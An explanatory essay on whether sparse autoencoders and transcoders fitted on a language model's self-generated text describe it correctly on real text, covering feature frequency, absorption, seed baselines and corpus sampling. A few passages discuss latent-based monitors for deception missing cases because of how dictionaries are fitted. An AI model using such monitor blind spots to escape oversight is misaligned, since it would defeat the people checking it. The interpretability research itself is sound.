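# Do sparse dictionaries and circuits fitted on a language model's own text hold on real text?

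## What is fitted, on what text, and what transfer means

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are called the model's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so they want to know what these numbers represent. A single coordinate is often hard to interpret because it can respond to several unrelated things. A widely held hypothesis, superposition, explains this by proposing that the model represents each feature (a language, a topic, a grammatical role) as a direction in activation space, with many more such directions than dimensions. This works because only a few features are present on any one token.

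Sparse dictionaries are based on this hypothesis. Researchers run a model over a large body of text, record the activations, and fit a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. They then label each direction by inspecting the texts on which it is active. Some also trace how the directions in one layer affect those in later layers.

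All of this needs text, usually a public collection of web pages. When the right text is not public, unknown or scarce, researchers can have the model generate text instead. In use, however, the model processes text from people, websites and other programs. A dictionary fitted on text the model generated is therefore useful to the extent that it transfers, meaning that it still describes the model correctly on real text. Real text here means documents from the pretraining corpus or from deployment that the model did not generate for the experiment.

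### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and turns it into a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

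ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training looks for the weights that minimise, on average over the tokens of some corpus,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which keeps most latents at zero on most tokens. Because this penalty grows with the size of an activation, it also shrinks the latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues prefer a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty from the loss and lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly.

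A latent is a unit of the fitted dictionary. A feature is a property that the model itself represents. Latents are meant to capture features, but the two equations don't guarantee that they do.

Transcoders have almost the same form and a different target. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that transforms every token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a sparse network to predict the MLP's output from its input:

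$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

An SAE describes a state of the model, whereas a transcoder imitates one step of its computation. This makes transcoders convenient for finding circuits. A circuit is a set of model parts or latents, together with the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on some task. To find one, researchers pick prompts that show the behaviour, calculate how much each earlier part contributes to each later one, and prune all but the largest contributions. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ in one layer to latent $j$ in a later layer, on a given token, is a product:

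$$z_i(x)\,\big(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

Here $f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes, and $f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction to which latent $j$ responds. The factor in brackets, which Dunefsky and colleagues call input-invariant, depends only on the transcoders' weights. In their example, an experiment on one prompt shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but not whether English surnames would do the same. The weights can at least show whether the connection exists.

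The bracketed factor is constant only once the transcoder has been trained, and its vectors were learned from a particular corpus. This complicates transfer, because a different corpus could have produced different latents and different connections between them.

### Measuring the fit

Three numbers recur in almost every experiment on dictionaries.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. If 60, 80 and 100 of a dictionary's 16,384 latents are active on three tokens, its L0 on those tokens is 80, about half a percent of the latents.

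The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the dictionary's mean squared reconstruction error divided by the mean squared error of guessing the average activation for every token. If these errors are 10 and 50, FVU is 0.2 and explained variance is 0.8.

Loss increase is how much the model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. An increase of 0.1 nats per token, for example from 3.0 to 3.1, means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens falls by about 10%.

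The last two can disagree, because a small error may fall along a direction that later layers depend on. The scale used for the loss also matters. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE. Measured against the damage from setting the activations to zero, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 98.2% figure makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any replacement scores well by comparison.

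All three numbers are averages over the tokens of some evaluation text, so a dictionary has one set of values per corpus. The denominator of FVU is the spread of the activations, which is smaller on a narrow corpus than on a varied one. In the example above, an error of 10 on text with twice the spread would give an FVU of 0.1, although the reconstructions are no closer. It is fairer to compare the dictionary with one fitted on real text, using the same evaluation text for both.

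### Why the text might come from the model

The usual practice is to fit on public web text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, streamed FineWeb, a large public web corpus, through three language models and used 500 million tokens for their reference dictionaries. Web text is a stand-in for what the model saw in training, and for many models nobody outside the developer can check how good a stand-in it is. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Fitting a dictionary requires access to activations, which in practice often means a model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of such models,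 averaged 30. (The score covers much besides data, and IBM, which also releases open models, reached 95.)

Another reason is that data can be scarce. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites biology and robotics, where data is expensive to produce.

The more theoretical argument is that a language model already is an estimate of its training distribution. Write $p_{\text{data}}(s)$ for the probability of a text $s$ in the real distribution and $p_{\text{model}}(s)$ for the probability that the model generates it. The second is a product over tokens,

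$$p_{\text{model}}(s) = \prod_t p_{\text{model}}(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

so drawing one token after another yields a sample from it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining in just these terms, as density estimation: the base model, which is the model after pretraining only, approximates the distribution of its training text. Further training to converse turns it into a chat model and moves $p_{\text{model}}$ away from that target. The argument is therefore at its strongest for base models.

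Even there the two distributions differ. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of training data, and they derive a lower bound on certain errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) examines a different kind of gap. It uses one language model as the "true" distribution, so that every sequence has a known probability, and trains a second model on samples from the first. In one experiment, a GPT-2-medium network trained on a million samples gave most ill-formed sequences more probability than the true distribution did. These models were small by present standards, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size in a current model.

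Whether such differences matter to a dictionary is another matter, because training an SAE involves only the activations that a text produces. Let $h(s)$ be the activations on text $s$ and $\ell_\theta$ the loss of a dictionary with weights $\theta$. Fitting under a distribution $p$ means looking for

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[\ell_\theta(h(s))\big].$$

The question of transfer is how well $\theta_{p_{\text{model}}}$, fitted under one distribution, describes activations under the other, $p_{\text{data}}$. For any dictionary the gap between its two average losses is

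$$\sum_s \big(p_{\text{data}}(s) - p_{\text{model}}(s)\big)\,\ell_\theta(h(s)).$$

A text adds a lot to this sum when its two probabilities differ greatly and the dictionary also reconstructs it badly. Wrong birthdays probably add little, since a false date is likely to need much the same latents as a true one. A file format that the model handles well but almost never generates unprompted is a worse case, because the dictionary is fitted on little or no text in that format and may have no latent for it.

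### Features of the model or features of the corpus

Researchers disagree about what a dictionary is supposed to describe, and this disagreement underlies the practical question. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) says true features should be a property of the model's weights, recognisable without the full dataset. Small artificial networks that demonstrate superposition meet this requirement, because someone can see from their weights which directions matter. For real models, Heimersheim proposes testing whether someone could distinguish five SAE latents from five made-up directions with similar properties, using the weights and perhaps a single prompt but not the dataset.

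Two hypothetical cases illustrate how an SAE's latents can reflect the text it was fitted on rather than the features the model uses. In the first, a researcher fits an SAE on text that includes Wikipedia, which the model's training corpus did not. Heimersheim expects the SAE to contain a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, although the model had no need for a direction dedicated to it. In the second, an SAE fitted while a model plays Civilization and Risk has a latent that looks like "strategic deception". The model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games happen to cluster. A monitor built on that latent would miss deception elsewhere.

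Heimersheim objects to latents that exist because a concept is common in the dictionary's training text, whether or not the model uses that concept. The objection does not cover a dictionary that lacks a feature because the concept never came up in that text. Fitting the dictionary on text sampled from the model would presumably remove most of the Wikipedia latents in the first example, since a model that never saw the citation syntax would seldom generate it. But Heimersheim adds that even an SAE fitted on the model's exact training set could have the problem, and a sample that imitates that set carries the same risk.

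Chughtai and Bushnaq, in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, give a case where no choice of text would help. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can use one for each combination, so that one is active per object, or two for colour and two for shape, so that two are active. The sparsity term favours the first solution, whose latents are compositions of the features the model uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq regard transcoders as a partial remedy, because they use some information about what the model computes, but doubt that any current method handles every such case.

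The opposing, more modest view is that a dictionary describes a model on a corpus, and is good if the description is accurate and useful there. Heimersheim grants that on this view one would not expect latents to line up with the model's own units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths also rise and fall together, a single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs them just as well with a lower sparsity penalty. This supports the more modest view by showing that the corpus limits what any dictionary can distinguish. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post adds that someone may know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe unless they know what A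 and B are.

Good reconstruction will not decide between the two views. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Heimersheim sorted the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This amounts to a dictionary with an L0 of 1, and it explained 72–87% of the variance. SAEs often explain more than 90%, but plain clustering achieves most of that. Heimersheim counts the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

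A transfer test has a similar limit. Failure on real text counts against a latent on either view. A latent that succeeds meets the standard of the modest view, but someone who shares Heimersheim's worry can reply that both corpora may contain the same structure without the model using it.

### Three claims and three factors

"The dictionary transfers" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

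The weakest claim is that the reconstruction transfers, meaning that the dictionary's L0, FVU and loss increase on real text stay close to those of a dictionary fitted on real text. This is enough for someone who needs a faithful sparse summary of the activations and does not care which latents it uses.

A stronger claim is that fitting on either text yields the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues show that two dictionaries can reconstruct activations nearly equally well but share few latents, even when both are fitted on the same kind of text. They compared dictionaries fitted on small random portions of the activation stream with a reference dictionary fitted on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as a strict match if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with the same reference latent, each with cosine similarity above 0.7. For one SAE type (BatchTopK) on Gemma-2-2B,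 the 5-million-token dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2.2% of its latents were strict matches. At 50 million tokens, the share was 28.9%.

Low figures like these need a baseline. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, though they differed only in random initialisation. The seed baseline is the agreement between dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, and a change of text can explain only a drop in agreement below that baseline.

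Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem on when two dictionaries must converge on the same latents as data grows. It requires, among other conditions, that the best solution be unique apart from the order of the latents, and that both runs minimise the same average loss over the same distribution. Fitting one dictionary on $p_{\text{model}}$ instead of $p_{\text{data}}$ breaks the second condition unless the two distributions are the same, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this dictionary will match one fitted on real text, however much text the model generates.

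The third claim is that latents keep their meanings across corpora, so a label based on one corpus is still right on another. Pairing latents does not ensure this. In one moderately similar pair from Ghosh and colleagues, the small dictionary's latent responded to medical vocabulary, while its partner in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a highly similar pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

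The same direction can have different meanings on different text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences from four corpora that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset described historical events with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. Annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average. The study covered only 25 neurons and the top ten sentences per corpus, but the warning also applies to latents. Using a latent as a monitor, as in the deception example, depends on this third claim.

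Experiments on transfer also tend to change several things at once. The text may come from a person, the studied model or another model. It may be web pages, code, instructions or conversation. The activations may come from a base model or a chat model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for chat models in *Gemma Scope 2* that differ from their base-model counterparts in all three respects, because the team tuned them on rollouts, the chat models' generated responses to given prompts. If such a dictionary did badly on news articles processed by the base model, the cause might be that a model generated its training text, that the text was conversation, or that the chat model's further training had changed its activations. The first problem would call for real text, the second for a wider range of prompts, and the third for a new fit on the base model's own activations.

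## How the training text decides which features a dictionary holds

Fitting a dictionary means minimising an average over tokens, so a feature's influence on the result depends on how often it occurs in the text. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength $a_i$, and that its direction is at right angles to every other feature's. Without a latent for it, each of those tokens adds $a_i^2$ to the squared error. With a latent that points in the feature's direction and has activation $z$, each adds $(a_i - z)^2 + \lambda z$ to the loss instead, which is lowest at $z = a_i - \lambda/2$ (provided the feature is stronger than $\lambda/2$). The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

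$$p_i\,(a_i - \lambda/2)^2,$$

the feature's frequency times the error that the latent removes, net of the sparsity penalty.

A dictionary with $N$ latents reaches its lowest loss by covering the $N$ features for which this number is largest. It omits the rest, however clearly the model represents them. The text determines how often each feature occurs, and the model mostly determines how strong it is. If $\lambda$ is small, a feature that becomes ten times rarer has to be about three times as strong to stay in the dictionary.

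Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, put the argument in a more general form. They write the expected loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents devoted to feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on tokens with that feature. If all features are equally strong and need one latent each, the best dictionary covers the $N$ most frequent ones. The derivation assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that features don't overlap, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real activations violate both assumptions.

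Experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, support the role of frequency but show that the number of latents isn't the only limit. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and fitted SAEs with 3,200 latents, one for each feature. When the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 per million samples to 6 per hundred, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other types mostly failed even then, so TopK gives the cleaner evidence that rarity itself makes features harder to recover, probably because rare features provide too few examples to learn from.

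Better training can recover some of the rare features that standard recipes miss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divides 16,384 known features into five groups by frequency. Its training method, BeFOND, recovered more features in every group than standard recipes did, including the rarest.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known measurement on a production model, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized chat model. To check whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out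 the concept. They tested 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each concept appears in text.

Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones mostly did not. A latent counted as alive if it was active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. For all three SAEs, the chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead and 12 million were alive, so a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent at slightly under one mention per 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept mentioned once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

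Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. A missing latent does not always mean missing information, because a combination of broader latents can identify a concept. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this result depended on a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in the model's pretraining text, because the two texts were so similar. If only the pretraining frequency mattered, because a model represents common concepts more distinctly, a corpus sampled from the model could under-represent a concept without much harm.

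Experiments that fit dictionaries for the same model on different text suggest that the dictionary's training text matters too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fitted SAEs only on medical text and compared them with SAEs that had the same number of latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection fitted on general text. The medical SAEs had more specific and more interpretable medical latents.

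Even a different selection from the same stream of text has an effect. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. In Gemma-2-2B, the second method raised the average size of the selected activations by 29% at a budget of 5 million tokens. Across their experiments, the SAEs fitted this way generally reconstructed activations less well, but their latents got better automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons. (These scores measure how well a description written by a language model predicts when a latent is active.)

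### A feature that becomes ten times rarer

Suppose a feature occurs once per million tokens of real text. A corpus of 100 million tokens of real text then contains about 100 examples. If the feature occurs a tenth as often in the model's own text, a corpus of the same length sampled from the model contains about ten.

Which features a dictionary holds also depends on its width. The table uses the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet as a rough guide, assuming that a feature's frequency in the dictionary's training text is the one that counts.

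| Alive latents | Frequency for even odds of a latent | Feature in real text (1 per million) | Feature in sampled text (1 per 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 10 times too rare | 100 times too rare |
| 1 million | 1 per million | about even odds | 10 times too rare |
| 12 million | 1 per 12 million | 12 times the threshold | about even odds |

The smallest dictionary probably lacks the feature on either text, so the change doesn't affect it. The middle one goes from even odds of having the feature to probably lacking it, and the largest goes from probably having it to even odds. In general, a tenfold drop in frequency puts at risk the features whose real-text frequency lies between $1/n$ and $10/n$, where $n$ is the number of alive latents. For a dictionary with 16,384 alive latents, these are features that occur roughly 60 to 600 times per million tokens. They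 are replaced by features that occur more often in the model's own text than in its training text.

Generating a billion tokens would bring the number of examples back to 100, which helps if the dictionary had too few to learn from. But every other feature would also have ten times as many examples, so this one would still rank just as low in the competition for latents. Improving its chances of getting one would take a wider dictionary or text in which the feature is more common.

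The missing feature affects one token in a million on real text, so even a very poor reconstruction of that token barely changes the average FVU or loss increase. Someone who needs the feature has to look for it specifically.

### Narrow text, splitting and absorption

Narrow text has the opposite effect. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the next latent goes to the feature for which

$$p_i\,\big[L_i(n_i) - L_i(n_i + 1)\big]$$

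is largest. If the corpus contains few features, the dictionary soon covers them all and further latents can only subdivide what it already has. This lowers the loss when a feature has internal structure. Michaud and colleagues fitted SAEs to points on a circle and found that additional latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs.

A common feature of this kind can also crowd out rare ones on broad text. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature had such structure, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. Extra latents soon stopped helping when their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic.

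In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for question marks, periods and commas. Templeton and colleagues observed splitting as they widened their dictionaries. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest, so not all of the new latents were subdivisions.

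In these cases the dictionary grew while the text stayed the same. Narrowing the text at a fixed dictionary width should have a similar effect, since it also raises the number of latents per feature, but this is an inference from the model above that these experiments did not test. Spare capacity was useful in the medical SAEs, where it gave finer medical detail. But in the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs explained 71% of the variance while missing most of the features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* therefore goes too far when it concludes, from how little variance its SAEs left unexplained, that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires.

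Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent that responds to female names, alongside a more specific latent for "Lily". Training tends to turn the first into a latent for every female name except Lily, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "female name" and "Lily" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. If the dictionary uses a separate latent for each, the penalty on the word "Lily" is about $2\lambda$. If the Lily latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The general latent then does not activate on that word. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, states formally that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

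The review cites a survey of many dictionaries in which mean absorption rates rose with width and sparsity, reaching about 0.35. The evidence on trained models is narrow because the tests cover only latents for a word's first letter. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that the metric was designed for a different part of the network.

The training text probably affects where these gaps appear. If "Lily" is too rare in a corpus to get its own latent, no separate latent can absorb the general "female name" latent's response to it. A corpus in which "Lily" is common makes the gap more likely, and the gap remains when someone applies the dictionary to other text. A monitor that relied on the "female name" latent would then miss "Lily", although the label looked correct.

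The available evidence does not establish a simple rule linking a feature's frequency to its absorption. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against splitting and absorption, compared frequency with absorption rate for 26 first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B. The correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant, and the rank correlation of 0.40 was barely significant. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1. However, these results concern the frequency of the general features, while the argument above concerns the frequency of the specific ones.

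### Latents as the topics of a corpus

If frequency has so much influence, perhaps a dictionary is best regarded as a summary of its corpus. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give this view a mathematical basis. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes that recur across a collection. In their version, a document's embedding $D$ (a vector that represents the whole document) is a sum of topic directions, the columns of $W$, with non-negative strengths $a$ and some random noise. Finding the most probable strengths for a given document then means minimising

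$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|_2^2 + \beta\|a\|_1,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\beta$ controls how improbable large strengths are. Multiplied by $2\sigma^2$, this is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are thematic components, better suited to exploring a collection than to controlling a model one latent at a time.

The derivation shows that an SAE can be read as a topic model. It requires strong assumptions, including that topics occur independently, and it doesn't rule out that the themes are also features the model uses.

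A control experiment suggests that the training text only partly determines which features a dictionary holds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted SAEs to a trained GPT-2 and to a copy with random weights. When they repeated the fit from a different random seed, a large share of the latents reappeared on the trained network, but a much smaller share did on the random one. If dictionaries only summarised text, there would be no reason to expect this difference. However, automated interpretability scores could be high even for the random network, so a latent with a convincing description may reflect patterns in the text that the model never learned to use.

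### What changes when the text stays the same

Two dictionaries can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with their text. To measure this, researchers first need to decide which latents correspond, because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. The standard approach scales every decoder direction to length 1, computes the cosine similarity between each direction $d_j$ in one dictionary and each direction $d'_k$ in the other, and looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

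$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big).$$

The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 to latents 1 and 2 of the other dictionary, and latent B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. Choosing each latent's nearest neighbour would match both A and B to latent 1. The algorithm instead matches A to 2 and B to 1, for a total of 1.65, because the other one-to-one pairing totals only 1.00. In practice the two methods give similar results. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents they matched overlapped by about 98%.

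Paulo and Belrose got their figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B by pairing the decoder and encoder directions separately and counting only strict matches, as Ghosh and colleagues later did. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they also compared two SAEs with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M and found that the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same data in the same order. For Pythia, the data came from the model's own training corpus, so a poor choice of text cannot explain why the two SAEs differed.

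Additional runs did not resolve the disagreement. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

A seed baseline, the overlap between dictionaries fitted on the same text with different random seeds, can change the conclusion of a comparison between corpora. Suppose two dictionaries fitted on real text share 30% of their latents, while one fitted on model-sampled text shares 25% with one fitted on real text. The change of text then accounts for about five percentage points of the mismatch. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute the full 75% to the text.

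*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares SAEs fitted on embeddings of astronomy papers with SAEs fitted on embeddings of machine-learning papers and finds most latents badly misaligned. The misalignment grew with the number of latents and with the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose found that increasing either number also reduces agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, so without a baseline it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the subject matter. Even some pairs with a similarity above 0.95 had little meaning in common, such as one latent for substructure in dark matter and galaxies and another for subgraphs.

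No single figure can serve as the baseline for every comparison. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia-70M from three seeds and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The stable share also rose with more training text. With 64 active, it went from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion, counting only latents that were active often enough to judge and that matched in either both other runs or neither. The baseline therefore has to use the same model, layer, width, sparsity and token budget as the comparison.

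A fairer baseline for comparing dictionaries fitted on different corpora would probably fit two dictionaries on separate samples of real text, with a different random seed for each. Lim and colleagues gave all their runs the same data in the same order and note that this likely makes latents easier to match, an advantage that dictionaries from different corpora don't have.

Rare latents complicate the comparison further, because they are vulnerable both to a change of text and to a change of seed. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted 96 SAEs to GPT-2 and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Frequency alone is still a weak guide. Lim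 and colleagues could predict stability much better by adding other statistics from a single run, such as how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours'. (On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.87.)

The most convincing evidence that training on sampled text removes a latent would be that the latent appears in nearly every run on real text and in none on sampled text. Even then, the information may survive in another form. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. In an artificial example where 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane, the SAEs recovered the plane but divided it up differently in each run.

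Longer training doesn't remove the instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE, with ReLU and the penalty from the basic loss, had almost no unstable latents at a similar L0, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable and explained nearly as much variance as a standard one, but the method requires fitting several dictionaries first.

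Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead change how a single SAE is fitted, requiring each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of exactly 1. This constraint removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. On Gemma-2-2B, it made dictionaries from different seeds more similar and nearly eliminated dead latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) targets the same problem by penalizing the SAE's weights.

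A more stable method would make the effect of changing the text easier to detect, but only if the stability is genuine. Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs, an earlier proposal, appeared stable because their runs shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. Its SAEs all started from the same random seed, which may have inflated the agreement that other researchers found between SAEs for neighbouring layers. A comparison between sampled and real text could also overstate agreement if both dictionaries started from the same weights, because latents that hardly moved during training would match regardless of the text.

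## Sampling a corpus from the model and checking what it covers

If a feature's frequency in the text affects whether it gets a latent, sampling the text is part of fitting the dictionary. A researcher has to decide what to give the model as a starting point and how to pick each next token from its predictions, then check what the resulting corpus contains.

### From an empty page to a whole conversation

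Unconditional sampling suits base models. The researcher gives the model only its beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text. A sampler draws tokens one at a time from the model's predictions until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. Without further adjustments, this yields a sample from $p_{\text{model}}$. Cho and colleagues built the FaithfulSAE corpora this way from eight base models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The method needs no outside text, but the researcher can't control the topics.

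Chat models normally process conversations, so a corpus for them usually starts from prompts. The researcher takes user prompts from an existing collection, puts each into the model's chat template (the markers that show where each turn begins and ends), and records the model's activations on its own reply. A small set of prompts can produce a large corpus. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) turned 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, into 430,122 sentences of reasoning and fitted SAEs to the average activation of each sentence. But the prompts limit the topics, so a corpus built from exam questions will contain little casual conversation.

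Public collections of conversations already contain replies, mostly from models other than the one being studied. *Breaking the Block* (2025) assembled a pool of 4.8 million such dialogues and fitted each of its dictionaries for Llama and Qwen chat models on about 41 million tokens, a small part of the pool. This is the right kind of text, and it's not obvious that who wrote the replies matters enough to justify generating new ones. To judge that, I would want to compare two dictionaries fitted on replies to the same prompts. That comparison comes later, but results from a different interpretability tool give a hint.

 

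*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trained language models to interpret another model's activations, using 50 million tokens in each run. Replacing FineWeb with the studied model's own step-by-step reasoning raised the average benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274 over three seeds. This changed both the author and the kind of text, so the gain may have little to do with who wrote it.

When no suitable prompts exist, a chat model can write the user's turns too. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the model only the part of the chat template that opens a user's turn, and the model continued it with a plausible question or request. When the model ended the turn, they added the marker for the assistant's turn and the model generated a reply. For longer conversations, they then opened another user turn. At that point the model, especially the smaller of the two tested, sometimes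 failed to write as the user, so they added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to prevent this.

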